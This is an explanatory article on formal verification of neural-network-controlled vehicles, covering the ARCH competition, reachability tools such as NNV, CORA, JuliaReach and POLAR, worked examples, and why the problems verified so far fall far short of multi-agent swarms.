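# How many neural-controlled vehicles verification tools have handled, and how that compares with proposed military swarms

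## How closed-loop verification works and what its size figures count

A neural network control system is a physical system, such as a car, a drone or a spacecraft, controlled by a neural network that receives measurements of the system's state. Closed-loop verification means proving by computation that the network and the vehicle, acting on each other over time, satisfy a stated property from every starting state in a given set. The property might be that no collision occurs in the next five seconds, or that a drone reaches a target altitude and stays there. Several research groups have written software to do this, including NNV, CORA, JuliaReach and POLAR. Since 2019, many of these groups have compared results in a yearly "friendly competition" at ARCH, a workshop on the verification of continuous and hybrid systems.

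Whether such a proof could cover a military swarm depends first on the number of vehicles, the size of the neural network and the length of the flight. Published results include figures for all three, but problems with the same figure can differ greatly in difficulty.

### The loop

*POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes the loop as four modules. The plant, which is the physical vehicle, moves according to a differential equation, ẋ(t) = f(x(t), u(t)), where x lists the state variables (such as positions, speeds and angles) and u is the control input. At times 0, δ, 2δ and so on, a preprocessing module converts the sensor readings into the form the network needs. For collision avoidance, it might turn two positions into one distance. The network computes an output from those numbers, and a postprocessing module scales or clips it to what the actuators can deliver. The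 controller holds the resulting input u constant until the next evaluation, while the vehicle keeps moving. A control step is one evaluation of the network and the motion that follows it, and δ is the control period.

Wang and colleagues consider only feedforward networks, in which numbers pass through a series of layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

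A computer can follow this loop step by step from one starting state and plot the trajectory. Verification is harder because it must cover a set of infinitely many starting states.

### Reachable sets and the three verdicts

The reachable set is the set of all states the system can be in at a given time, having started anywhere in the initial set. For general nonlinear systems exact reachability is undecidable: no algorithm can settle, in every case, whether the system reaches a given state. The tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the whole reachable set and usually some states that cannot occur. Wang and colleagues give the common scheme. It starts from the initial set X₀ and repeats three operations for each control step i:

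1. Compute a set Uᵢ that contains every output the network could give for a state in Xᵢ.
2. Compute a set that contains every motion of the vehicle during the control step, for any start in Xᵢ and any held input in Uᵢ.
3. Take a set that contains every state in which that motion can end, call it Xᵢ₊₁, and begin the next step from there.

After K rounds, the sets from the second operation together contain every state the system can reach in K control steps. If none of these sets touches the unsafe region, no real trajectory does, and the tool returns "verified". A method is sound if that verdict is never wrong for the model the user supplied.

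An overlap with the unsafe region gives the verdict "unknown", because the overlapping states may be real or may be among the extra ones. To return "falsified", a tool needs a counterexample, which is one starting state whose trajectory breaks the property. According to *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), CORA searches for one by simulating random runs. If a run violates the property, CORA recomputes it with reachability analysis, because simulations are not sound.

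Extra states accumulate because whatever the computation adds in one control step becomes part of the starting set for the next. Much of the excess comes from losing track of which states go with which inputs. Suppose a network brakes harder when the gap to the car ahead is small. A method that keeps only the range of possible gaps and the range of possible braking forces must allow for a small gap combined with weak braking, a pair that never occurs. After enough steps, the computed set can become too large to be useful. In the competition's spacecraft docking problem, CORA's simulated runs look stable, but its computed set grows rapidly over time, so the verdict is unknown. Splitting the initial set into smaller sets and analysing each one gives a more precise result but takes longer.

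### Why simulation proves nothing about untested starts

Testing can find failures but cannot prove that none exist, since rare catastrophic ones may remain (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021). *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) gives a numerical example. ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system that issues turn advisories to an unmanned aircraft (the "ownship") when another aircraft (the "intruder") comes near. An early prototype replaced its very large lookup table with 45 small neural networks.

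Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters each. A batch contained 17.07 unsafe encounters on average when both aircraft were at the same altitude, and 0.07 when their vertical separation shrank during the encounter. The second average amounts to seven unsafe encounters in 150 million runs, so at least 93 of the 100 batches contained none, even though the system was unsafe.

The random simulations also missed whole regions of unsafe states. In encounters with shrinking vertical separation, the fastest ownship in any unsafe run flew at 343 feet per second, but Bak and Tran found an unsafe case at 964.1 feet per second by working backwards from collisions. Simulation is still the natural way to estimate how often a system fails in realistic traffic, but it can't guarantee safety from starting states that nobody simulated.

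### The network alone and the network in the loop

Much of the literature on neural network verification concerns the network by itself. For ACAS Xu, for example, researchers have often checked whether the network commands a turn when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. This property is open-loop because it constrains only the input and output of a single evaluation, not how the aircraft responds or what the network commands a second later. When Bak and Tran analysed the closed loop, they usually found real collisions in under a minute, even though they assumed perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flies straight. In one case, the ownship was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the advisory turned it back in.

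Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, describe VNN-COMP as the competition for open-loop properties and the ARCH category for neural network control systems (AINNCS) as the one for closed-loop behaviour. Size figures for one do not apply to the other. Sasaki and colleagues call the networks in their closed-loop problems "fairly simple" compared with some of the networks that tools can analyse in isolation. A proof about a large policy network on its own is therefore little evidence that anyone could verify the drone it controls.

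### Several agents

With more than one vehicle, it matters what each controller takes as its input. Gates, Newton and Gatsis (2023), in *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, distinguish three architectures:

- centralised control, in which each agent's input depends on the states of all agents;
- distributed control, in which it depends on the states of some of the other agents, its neighbours;
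- decentralised control, in which it depends only on the agent's own state.

These definitions are narrower than everyday usage. A drone that runs its own network on board and steers by the positions of nearby drones counts as under distributed control here, although many people would call it decentralised because no central computer controls it.

An analyst can join all the agents' states into one long state and treat them as a single "stacked" system. The analyst can also use decomposition, analysing each agent separately with bounds on the states of the neighbours it depends on. Gates and colleagues use decomposition because under distributed control each agent depends only on its neighbours, and solving many small problems can take much less computation than solving one large one.

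### Eight figures, and how each can mislead

Eight figures describe the size of a closed-loop result: vehicles, neural-controlled agents, state dimensions, neurons and layers, control steps, the width of the initial set, computing time, and the verdict. The problems in the 2026 competition report show that quoting any one of these alone can mislead.

The vehicle count is the easiest figure to inflate, because it can include vehicles that no neural network controls. A neural-controlled agent is a vehicle whose own inputs come from a neural network. In VerticalCAS, a competition problem on aircraft collision avoidance, two aircraft approach each other, but only the ownship responds to a network. The intruder holds a constant horizontal course. The docking problem has an active spacecraft, which a network controls, and a passive one. Each problem therefore has two vehicles but only one neural-controlled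 agent.

A benchmark can also use many networks to control one aircraft. VerticalCAS has nine and ACAS Xu has 45, because the controller switches between networks according to circumstances such as its previous advisory. The number of agents is also a poor measure of difficulty unless the agents react to one another. Ten drones under decentralised control that do not physically affect each other can be verified with ten single-vehicle analyses and a check that the resulting reachable sets stay apart.

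The number of state dimensions depends on how the system is modeled. VerticalCAS describes the geometry of two aircraft with three numbers (relative altitude, climb rate and time until they lose horizontal separation), while the competition's model of a single quadrotor uses twelve. The competition's simplest car model uses four, so a twelve-dimensional result could cover one drone modeled in detail or three cars modeled simply.

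The number of neurons and layers is a poor guide to how hard a controller is to verify. The competition's navigation problem, in which a robot must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, has two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA verified one in 2.3 seconds and the other in 412. The first was faster to verify because it was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points, while the second needed recursive splitting.

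The number of control steps depends on the control period as well as the horizon in seconds. The docking problem runs for 40 seconds with a control period of 1 second, which makes 40 steps. CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, runs for 10 seconds with a period of 0.02 seconds, which makes 500. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this high frequency makes the over-approximation looser and causes most tools to fail on CartPole, which has four state variables. A step count doesn't give the duration without the period, since 20 steps cover 1 second in the single-pendulum problem and 20 seconds in one of the problems about a cart on a spring.

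The width of the initial set is probably the figure readers overlook most easily, and it can decide whether a tool proves the property. For the quadrotor, the competition lets the three positions and three velocities start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. JuliaReach could not prove the property for that set, but it could for one between −0.004 and 0.004, which is a hundred times narrower in each of the six dimensions and so has a trillionth of the volume. CORA's CartPole result has a tick with an asterisk in the results table because CORA proved the property only for an initial set cut to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves under 3% of the original volume.

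Reported computing times depend on the machine and on whether they measure elapsed time or total processor time. Bak and Tran proved a restricted version of ACAS Xu safe in about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. That is up to 68 processor-hours, which is a fairer comparison with the 227 processor-hours they quote for an earlier analysis of a simpler system. Falsifying a property can also take less time than verifying it, because one trajectory that violates the property is enough. JuliaReach took 825 seconds to verify one double-pendulum controller and 0.4 seconds to falsify another.

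A "verified" result applies to a particular property of a particular model. Bak and Tran's proof covers a controller that rounds its inputs to a grid, and they warn that safety of the rounded system does not imply safety of the original. The tool immrax treats the network as acting continuously instead of holding each control input constant between updates. On the single pendulum, it returned "falsified", while CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, which do hold the input, returned "verified". These verdicts do not conflict, because they concern different systems.

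### A worked example: adaptive cruise control

The adaptive cruise control benchmark (ACC) is small enough to count in full. One car follows another and must keep a safe distance when the lead car suddenly brakes. Each car has a position x, a velocity v and an acceleration a, which obey

ẋ = v, v̇ = a, ȧ = −2a + 2a_c − 0.0001v²,

where a_c is the commanded acceleration and the last term stands for air drag. The actual acceleration follows the command with a short lag.

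The lead car's command is fixed at −2, so under these equations it slows from about 32 to roughly 23 metres per second in five seconds, whatever the car behind it does. The following car, called the ego car, gets its command from a network with five hidden layers of 20 neurons each. The network's five inputs are the set speed of 30, the desired time gap of 1.4 seconds, the ego car's velocity, the distance between the cars and their relative velocity.

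The property is that the distance never falls below a safe distance that grows with speed:

x_lead − x_ego ≥ 10 + 1.4 · v_ego.

The lead car starts 90 to 110 metres along the road at a speed of 32 to 32.2, and the ego car starts 10 to 11 metres along at a speed of 30 to 30.2. Both start with zero acceleration. In the worst starting case, the cars are 79 metres apart and the formula requires 52.28, which leaves a margin of 26.72 metres. A proof has to show that, from any combination of these starting values, the braking never uses up the margin within five seconds.

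| Figure | Adaptive cruise control benchmark |
|---|---|
| Vehicles | 2 |
| Neural-controlled agents | 1 (the ego car) |
| State dimensions | 6 (position, velocity and acceleration of each car) |
| Neurons and layers | 100 neurons, in 5 hidden layers of 20 |
| Control steps | 50 (5 seconds with a period of 0.1 seconds) |
| Width of the initial set | Lead car: 20 m and 0.2 m/s. Ego car: 1 m and 0.2 m/s. Accelerations: zero width |
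| Computing time | Depends on the tool and the machine |
| Verdict | Depends on the tool |

The lead car adds three dimensions and most of the uncertainty about position, but no second network or feedback loop. This benchmark is therefore a verified two-car system with only one neural-controlled agent.

Published versions of the adaptive cruise control benchmark differ, sometimes without changing its size figures. The code in JuliaReach's *Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC)* has seven variables, although the physical system has six, because it stores the held control input as an extra state that does not change between evaluations. VeriVITAL's *Control Systems*, a tutorial for NNV, divides each control period into integration steps of 0.01 seconds, which makes 500 integration steps but still 50 control steps. The tutorial also starts the lead car at 29 to 30 metres per second, gives the ego car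 a slightly wider range of speeds, and replaces the safe-distance formula with a minimum gap of 10 metres. A proof for the tutorial's version would therefore not be a proof for the competition's, even though both have the same number of vehicles, agents, dimensions, neurons and control steps.

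## How NNV, CORA, JuliaReach and POLAR compute reachable sets

All the tools follow the three-operation scheme described above and differ mainly in how they represent a set of states. A computer can't list infinitely many states, so each tool stores a formula with finitely many coefficients. The formula affects how much excess each operation adds, how long the operation takes, and whether the tool can record which control input belongs to which state.

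Most of these formulas represent the result of a weighted sum exactly, so the overestimate comes largely from the activation functions. A single neuron is enough to show how the methods differ.

### One neuron with an input between −1 and 2

A ReLU neuron with input x and output y is linear over any range of x that is entirely positive or entirely negative, so a tool can carry the set through it without error. If x lies between −1 and 2, the range includes both positive and negative inputs, and the neuron is "undecided" (often called "unstable" in the literature).

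An exact method splits the set at zero into two pieces, one with inputs from −1 to 0 and output 0, and one with inputs from 0 to 2 and an output equal to the input. Neither piece contains an impossible pair, but the tool must now carry two sets through the rest of the network, and the next undecided neuron can split each again. With k undecided neurons, the tool can end up with as many as 2^k sets, which is 1,024 for ten neurons and over a million for twenty.

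The alternative is to keep one set and accept some error. JuliaReach does this with zonotopes. A zonotope is a centre c plus any combination of fixed vectors g₁, …, gₚ, called generators, in which each coefficient varies between −1 and 1:

Z = { c + ζ₁g₁ + … + ζₚgₚ : −1 ≤ ζⱼ ≤ 1 }.

In one dimension this is an interval, and in two it is a polygon symmetric about its centre. For a ReLU with input between l and u, where l is negative and u positive, Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, use the enclosure

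y = λx + μ ± μ, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

For l = −1 and u = 2 this gives y = (2/3)x + 1/3 ± 1/3. The band contains every true output and touches the ReLU at x = −1, 0 and 2. It also contains outputs that cannot occur. At x = −1 it ranges from −2/3 to 0, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

In zonotope form, the input is x = 0.5 + 1.5ζ₁ and the output is y = 2/3 + ζ₁ + (1/3)ζ₂. Both expressions contain the coefficient ζ₁, which preserves the link between high inputs and high outputs. The new coefficient ζ₂ represents the enclosure error.

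The other tools use shapes that fit the ReLU more closely. NNV's approximate method uses a triangle, CORA can use a quadratic curve, and POLAR can use a Bernstein polynomial, which is a weighted average of the function's values at evenly spaced points. Their formulas give the following enclosures for this neuron.

| Method | Enclosure for x between −1 and 2 | Height of the band | Sets |
|---|---|---|---|
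| Exact split (NNV) | 0 up to x = 0, then x | 0 | 2 |
| Zonotope (JuliaReach) | (2/3)x + 1/3 ± 1/3 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Triangle (NNV, approximate) | From max(0, x) up to (2/3)(x + 1) | 0 to 0.67, depending on x | 1 |
| Quadratic (CORA) | (2/9)(x + 1)², with an error from −2/9 to 1/8 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Bernstein, degree 3 (POLAR) | (x + 1)²(8 − x)/27 − 4/27 ± 4/27 | 0.30 | 1 |

A Bernstein polynomial of degree 1 gives exactly the zonotope band, and higher degrees tighten it but add more terms. In every row, the error shrinks in proportion to the input range. For inputs between −0.5 and 1, the zonotope error is ±1/6 instead of ±1/3. This is one reason why narrow initial sets are easier to verify and why splitting helps.

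### How the error re-enters the loop

Suppose this neuron steers a vehicle over several control steps. The vehicle has position x on a line and velocity u. The controller sets u = −max(0, x) and holds it for half a second, so each control step replaces x with x − ½·max(0, x). This halves a positive position and leaves a negative one unchanged. If the vehicle starts between −1 and 2, it is between −1 and 1 after one step and between −1 and 0.5 after two.

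With the zonotope, the new position is

x − y/2 = (0.5 + 1.5ζ₁) − (1/3 + 0.5ζ₁ + ζ₂/6) = 1/6 + ζ₁ − ζ₂/6.

The two ζ₁ terms partly cancel because the formula accounts for the controller pushing back hardest when the vehicle is furthest out. The resulting range, −1 to 4/3, is one third too wide.

Now suppose a tool passes on only the range of the network's output, y. That range, 0 to 2, is exact, but the tool must then pair every possible position with every possible output, including x = −1 with the strongest push in the negative direction. After one step the computed position ranges from −2 to 2, and the range keeps growing.

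| Control steps completed | True range | Zonotope with shared coefficients | Exact output range, dependence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 2 | −1 to 2 | −1 to 2 |
| 1 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1.33 | −2 to 2 |
| 2 | −1 to 0.5 | −1 to 0.95 | −3 to 2 |
| 3 | −1 to 0.25 | −1 to 0.72 | −4 to 2 |

A tool can compute exact bounds on the network's output and still fail to verify the closed loop. A controller stabilises the system through the way its control input depends on the state. If the tool discards this dependence, the computed reachable set can grow even when every real trajectory converges.

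The table also shows that errors compound. At the second step the neuron's true input range is −1 to 1, for which the zonotope error would be ±0.25. The computed range is −1 to 1.33, so the error is ±0.29. In a larger network, the extra width can also push a neuron's range across zero, turning a neuron with no error into an undecided one. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* (Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, 2021) describes this accumulation as the main obstacle to chaining a program for the network to one for the vehicle, because each program uses its own kind of set and every conversion can lose dependence. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) addresses the same problem by writing the network and the vehicle as linear expressions in common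 symbols.

### NNV: star sets

NNV comes from Vanderbilt University and runs in MATLAB. Its basic object is the star set, which Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define as

Θ = { c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ : Pα ≤ q }.

Here c is an anchor point, the v are generators, and Pα ≤ q lists the linear inequalities that the coefficients α must satisfy. A zonotope is the special case in which the inequalities only keep each coefficient between −1 and 1. The general form is useful for ReLU networks because cutting a star along a plane only adds one inequality to the list.

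**The network.** In exact mode, NNV makes two copies of the star at each undecided neuron. One copy gets the inequality "input at most 0" and an output of zero for that neuron, and the other gets "input at least 0". In approximate mode, NNV keeps one star and encloses the neuron in the triangle from the table above, which adds a coefficient for the output and three inequalities. To find out whether a neuron is undecided, NNV may have to solve linear programs, which are optimisation problems with linear constraints. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reduces the number of these programs by first estimating each range from the coefficients alone.

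Tran and colleagues measured the trade-off between speed and precision by checking one property on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. The exact star method decided all 45 cases in 1,371 seconds. The approximate star method took 52 seconds and left 16 undecided, while a zonotope method took 3 seconds and left 43 undecided.

If the vehicle's equations are linear and in discrete time, the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and input, so the reachable set remains a star. For nonlinear equations, NNV passes the set to CORA, which propagates it with zonotopes. In an adaptive cruise control problem, switching from a linear to a nonlinear model made the analysis 22.7 times slower on average, although the nonlinear model only added a small friction term and used continuous time.

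For vehicles with linear dynamics, NNV writes the state and the control input in terms of the same coefficients α, which preserves the relation between them. But if k undecided neurons split each star at each control step, there can be up to 2^(kK) stars after K steps. With one undecided neuron per step, 50 steps could produce about 10¹⁵ stars. NNV's approximate mode avoids this by replacing all the stars at the end of each step with their interval hull, the smallest box that contains them. A box doesn't record relations between variables, so this loses some of the benefit of using stars.

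Schilling and colleagues found that NNV quickly lost precision on a unicycle model, and attributed this to the lost dependence. They were presenting a competing tool, but their explanation fits Tran and colleagues' own description of the hull and the conversion to CORA's zonotopes.

### CORA: polynomial zonotopes

CORA is a MATLAB toolbox from the Technical University of Munich. For neural network control systems it uses polynomial zonotopes, in which the coefficients may be multiplied together and raised to powers. Kochdumper and colleagues write such a set as

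{ c + Σᵢ (α₁^E₁ᵢ · … · αₚ^Eₚᵢ) Gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼHⱼ : −1 ≤ αₖ, βⱼ ≤ 1 },

where G and H hold the generators and E holds whole-number exponents. An α can appear in many terms and so ties them together. Each β appears in only one and typically stands for an error. The points (α, α²), for example, form an arc of a parabola. A polynomial zonotope describes that arc exactly, while an ordinary zonotope would need a parallelogram around it. This matters because the set of outputs of a network is often curved or dented.

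CORA computes the neural network's output set layer by layer. For each neuron, it bounds the input range, fits a quadratic to the activation function on that range, applies the quadratic to the whole set, and adds an interval to cover the largest gap between the quadratic and the true function. It does not split the set, even when many ReLU neurons could be either active or inactive.

Each quadratic layer makes the formula longer. Applying a quadratic to h dependent terms produces up to h + h(h + 1)/2 dependent terms, because each term can multiply itself and every other term. Ten terms become up to 65 after one layer and up to 2,210 after two. CORA therefore merges redundant terms and replaces others with a coarser enclosure. For some layers, it can also use straight-line enclosures, which add no dependent terms. For the six-layer ACAS Xu networks, Kochdumper and colleagues used quadratics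 in the first two layers and lines in the rest.

Like JuliaReach's code for adaptive cruise control, CORA stores the control input, which is held constant during each control step, as an extra state variable. It then propagates the vehicle's state and the input together, using an algorithm that approximates the vehicle's equations by polynomials and bounds the error. At the end of the step, it drops the input and keeps the vehicle's state.

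CORA computes the input from the state's formula, so both formulas contain the same α coefficients. CORA then joins the two by stacking their formulas, which keeps the relation between state and input, including its curved part. It loses any part of that relation in the β terms, because CORA treats each neuron's approximation error as independent of everything else.

### JuliaReach: zonotopes for the network, Taylor models for the vehicle

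JuliaReach is a set of open-source packages in the Julia language. It uses zonotopes for the network, as in the neuron example, and Taylor models for the vehicle. A Taylor model is a polynomial p over a box of variables plus a remainder interval Δ, and it represents all values p(x) + Δ. Schilling and colleagues give the example −0.5x² + 3x ± 0.1 for x between −1 and 1, which is a curve with a band of constant width around it.

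Taylor models suit differential equations because programs can add, multiply and integrate polynomials and keep a bound on the error. They don't pass directly through JuliaReach's network analysis, so each control step has four parts:

1. Convert the Taylor model of the current state into a zonotope.
2. Carry the zonotope through the network, layer by layer.
3. Convert the resulting set of control inputs into a Taylor model, and combine it with the Taylor model of the state.
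4. Carry the combined Taylor model through the vehicle's equations for one control period.

The first conversion loses information. Schilling and colleagues work through a two-variable case that starts with

0.6x₁² − 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 1.7.

A zonotope can represent the linear terms exactly. The term 0.6x₁² lies between 0 and 0.6, so the tool replaces it with 0.3 ± 0.3, which gives 2.0 − 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ ± 0.3. This keeps the correct range for the squared term but loses its dependence on x₁.

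They limit this loss in two ways. First, they use a zonotope with one group of generators for the linear part and a box for the rest, which converts back into a Taylor model without further error. Second, they keep the old Taylor model for the state and replace only the control inputs. This preserves the relations among positions, speeds and angles, including their nonlinear parts, from one control step to the next. The relation between the state and the new input still passes through the zonotope, and Kochdumper and colleagues identify this as JuliaReach's weak point.

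When the result is too loose, JuliaReach splits the initial set. For the unicycle, Schilling and colleagues split the range of one state variable into three parts and that of another into eight. They verified all 24 pieces in 93 seconds, or about four seconds each.

### POLAR: Taylor models throughout

*POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) avoids the conversion by using Taylor models for both the network and the vehicle. It represents every quantity as a polynomial in the initial state x₀ plus a remainder. Substituting a particular starting state gives a small box containing the state that trajectory reaches at the chosen time, so the method bounds individual trajectories as well as the whole set.

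For each layer of the neural network, POLAR writes the weighted sums as polynomials, fits another polynomial to each activation function, and substitutes the weighted sum into it. The result can have a very high degree, so POLAR moves all terms above a chosen degree into the remainder. The fitted polynomial can be a Taylor expansion, which needs a smooth activation function, or a Bernstein polynomial, which also works for ReLU, which has a kink.

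A closer approximation of a neuron's activation function does not always give a better result. Huang and colleagues compare two cubic approximations of a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function. The first had a remainder about half as wide as the second's, but nearly twice as wide after they inserted the same uncertain input into both. POLAR therefore computes both a Taylor and a Bernstein approximation and keeps the one with the smaller remainder after insertion.

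A remainder is a box, and each layer multiplies it by a matrix of weights. Drawing a new box around the result at each layer can make the remainder grow, which is called the wrapping effect. For example, if a computer turns a square by 45 degrees and draws an upright box around it, the box's sides are 1.41 times as long as the square's. If it turns that box by another 45 degrees and boxes it again, the sides are twice the original length, although the square itself, turned by 90 degrees, would still fit in a box of its original size. POLAR reduces this growth with "symbolic remainders". It stores the original box with the product of the matrices and computes an enclosing box only after the last layer.

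POLAR expresses both the control input and the state as polynomials in x₀, so it can substitute them directly into the vehicle's equations, hold the input constant, and compute Taylor models for the motion over the control period. As in CORA, this keeps the nonlinear part of the relation between input and state but loses any relation inside the remainder.

Kochdumper and colleagues argue that POLAR's remainders still grow quickly, and that CORA's error terms grow more slowly because they form a zonotope instead of a box. CORA came out ahead in most cases in their comparison, but they took the other tools' times from earlier papers, and CORA failed on one small problem that POLAR had verified. Their argument for zonotopes over boxes is sound in principle, but the size of the advantage probably depends on the problem.

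### CROWN-Reach and immrax

CROWN-Reach also uses Taylor models for the vehicle, but it bounds the network with CROWN, a method from open-loop verification. CROWN finds two linear functions of the network's input, one below the output and one above it. It begins at the output and works back through the layers, replacing each activation function with straight-line bounds. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability* makes the contrast with linear Taylor models:

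 passing a set forwards fixes each layer's approximation without regard to the layers after it, whereas the backward pass takes them into account and often gives tighter bounds at moderate extra cost. That paper, *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026), also gives the lower and upper functions the same slope. The network's output then has the form "linear function plus or minus an error", which is itself a Taylor model.

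CROWN-Reach likewise combines the network's linear bounds symbolically with the vehicle's Taylor models, which preserves the linear part of the controls' dependence on the vehicle's state. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the bounds on the network can run on a graphics processor and scale to very large networks, while the Taylor models run on ordinary processors. The tool must still compute the vehicle's motion, however fast it analyses the network. It also splits the state space and analyses the pieces in parallel.

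CROWN can also bound the network and vehicle together. For vehicles modeled in discrete time, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) treats each control step as a single computation and bounds each state variable at the end of the step. This preserves the dependence between the vehicle's state and the network's output within the step. If the next step starts from those separate bounds, it loses the relations between state variables.

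immrax, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, turns the problem of following a set into that of following one point in a larger system. In its interval version, that point holds the lower and upper limits of every state variable, so one simulated trajectory of the larger system traces a box that contains all trajectories of the original. A second version replaces the box with a polytope, a flat-sided shape given by linear inequalities, and follows it around a central trajectory. Both versions use CROWN for the network.

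This takes little computation because it needs only one trajectory. Since immrax supports only continuous feedback, it has no control steps. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute its different results on attitude control and the single pendulum to this difference in the model.

### What drives time and imprecision

The table gives the main driver of each cost. An asterisk marks an inference from the algorithm where the developers make no direct claim.

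| Tool | Time grows mainly with | Imprecision grows mainly with |
|---|---|---|
| NNV, exact (linear vehicles) | Undecided neurons and control steps | Nothing, as the result is exact |
| NNV, approximate | Undecided neurons* | Control steps* |
| CORA | Neurons, through terms added per layer* | Initial-set width* |
| JuliaReach | State dimensions | Control steps |
| POLAR | Initial-set width | Initial-set width |
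| CROWN-Reach | State dimensions* | Initial-set width* |
| immrax | State dimensions* | Initial-set width and horizon in seconds* |

The number of neurons affects computing time less than might be expected, except in exact analysis. Tumlin and colleagues attribute the exponential growth in computing time to the number of undecided activations, not the total number. For POLAR, Huang and colleagues show that time grows with the number of layers, or with its square when symbolic remainders are on. They verified a quadrotor with networks of two to five layers and 64 to 200 neurons per layer, and found that POLAR scaled well with both. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar pattern for α-CROWN, a version of CROWN that tunes the slopes of its bounds. Its time rose from about 3.3 seconds for two layers to 23.2 for six, but changed little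 with layer width. These times are for a network alone, and a closed-loop analysis has to repeat the calculation at every control step.

**Each control step** adds at least one more round of computation. In JuliaReach, it also adds another conversion, which Schilling and colleagues list among the three main limits on their method. Both the controller and the tool affect whether the error then grows or settles. In the one-neuron example, the zonotope's excess width was 0.33 after one step, 0.45 after two and 0.47 after three, because the controller shrank the old error almost as fast as the enclosure added new error.

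The clearest measurements are for **initial-set width**. Huang and colleagues varied it for a quadrotor with 12 state variables over 50 control steps, keeping the network and polynomial degree fixed. When they increased the set's radius from 0.05 to 0.4, POLAR's time rose from 270 to 1,271 seconds, and the remainder on one state variable became about 600 times as wide. At the larger radius, the analysis finished only with degree 4 and with both Bernstein polynomials and symbolic remainders switched on. They attribute this to a larger set making dependence harder to track and requiring more polynomial terms.

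The number of **state dimensions** limits the vehicle side of the calculation. Schilling and colleagues write that methods for high-dimensional nonlinear systems are generally not available, while their network analysis scales to realistic controllers. This is partly because the formulas get longer. A polynomial of degree 4 can have 210 terms in 6 variables and 1,820 in 12. The growth is faster when a tool splits the initial set, since halving the range of every variable gives 64 pieces in 6 dimensions and 4,096 in 12. A tool can split only the variables that matter most, as JuliaReach did for the unicycle, but this helps less when many variables contribute to the error.

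## What the tools proved in the ARCH competition, 2019 to 2026

None of the 12 problems in the 2026 competition has more than one neural-controlled agent. Three (adaptive cruise control, VerticalCAS and spacecraft docking) involve two vehicles, but a network controls only one. The other nine involve a single machine, such as a quadrotor, an airplane or a pendulum.

In at least the last five competitions, 2022 to 2026, no tool has been given a problem with two neural-controlled vehicles that react to each other, let alone a swarm. *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) used the same ten problems as the 2022 competition. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) added two, navigation and CartPole. The 2025 competition used the same 12, and Sasaki and colleagues kept them in 2026.

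### The 12 problems and their outcomes in 2026

The 12 problems split into 23 cases because some have several controllers or starting conditions. The table lists the sizes Sasaki and colleagues give, with control steps calculated from the horizon and control period. The last column shows the best result any of the four participating tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) achieved for the full initial set.

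| Problem | State dimensions | Hidden layers × neurons | Control steps | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 50 | Verified |
| Airplane | 12 | Not stated | 20 | Falsified |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 50 | Verified |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 6 | 3 × 64 | 30 | Verified |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 50 | Verified |
| Navigation | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | Both controllers verified |
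| Cart on a spring (TORA) | 4 | 3 × 20 for two of the three controllers | 10 or 20 | All three controllers verified |
| Double pendulum | 4 | Not stated | 20 | One controller verified, one falsified |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 | Unknown |
| CartPole | 4 | Not stated | 500 | Unknown |
| VerticalCAS | 3 | 5 × 20 in each of nine networks | 10 | Three cases verified, five falsified |
| Single pendulum | 2 | Not stated | 20 | Verified |

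Together the tools verified 14 cases and falsified seven, leaving only docking and CartPole unresolved. CROWN-Reach resolved all 21 by itself. CORA resolved 20 and also proved CartPole for a reduced initial set, while JuliaReach resolved 15. immrax produced six results, all for its own version of the problems, in which the network acts continuously. Its result for attitude control is unclear because the results table marks it as falsified but the accompanying text describes it as verified.

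The quadrotor is the largest system that any tool verified, with 12 state variables, 192 neurons and 50 control steps. The airplane also has 12 state variables, but JuliaReach found a violation within seven control periods, using only one starting state with every variable at its highest value. That result is little evidence of what the tools can prove about a system of that size.

In the organisers' 2025 report, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say that no network in the collection has more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers. The largest numbers of inputs and outputs are 12 and 6, both in the airplane problem. These limits come from different problems, so they don't describe one system that a tool has verified. The five-layer networks have 100 neurons each, the 512-neuron docking controller has two hidden layers and no proof for its full initial set, and the airplane controller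 fails its property.

### Rules, hardware and participants

AINNCS is a "friendly" competition, meaning the organisers publish every tool's verdicts and times but do not rank the tools. The participating developers also write the report and choose the problems on an online forum that anyone can join. Sasaki and colleagues warn that the compromises made in choosing the problems may favour some tools. The code behind the results is public.

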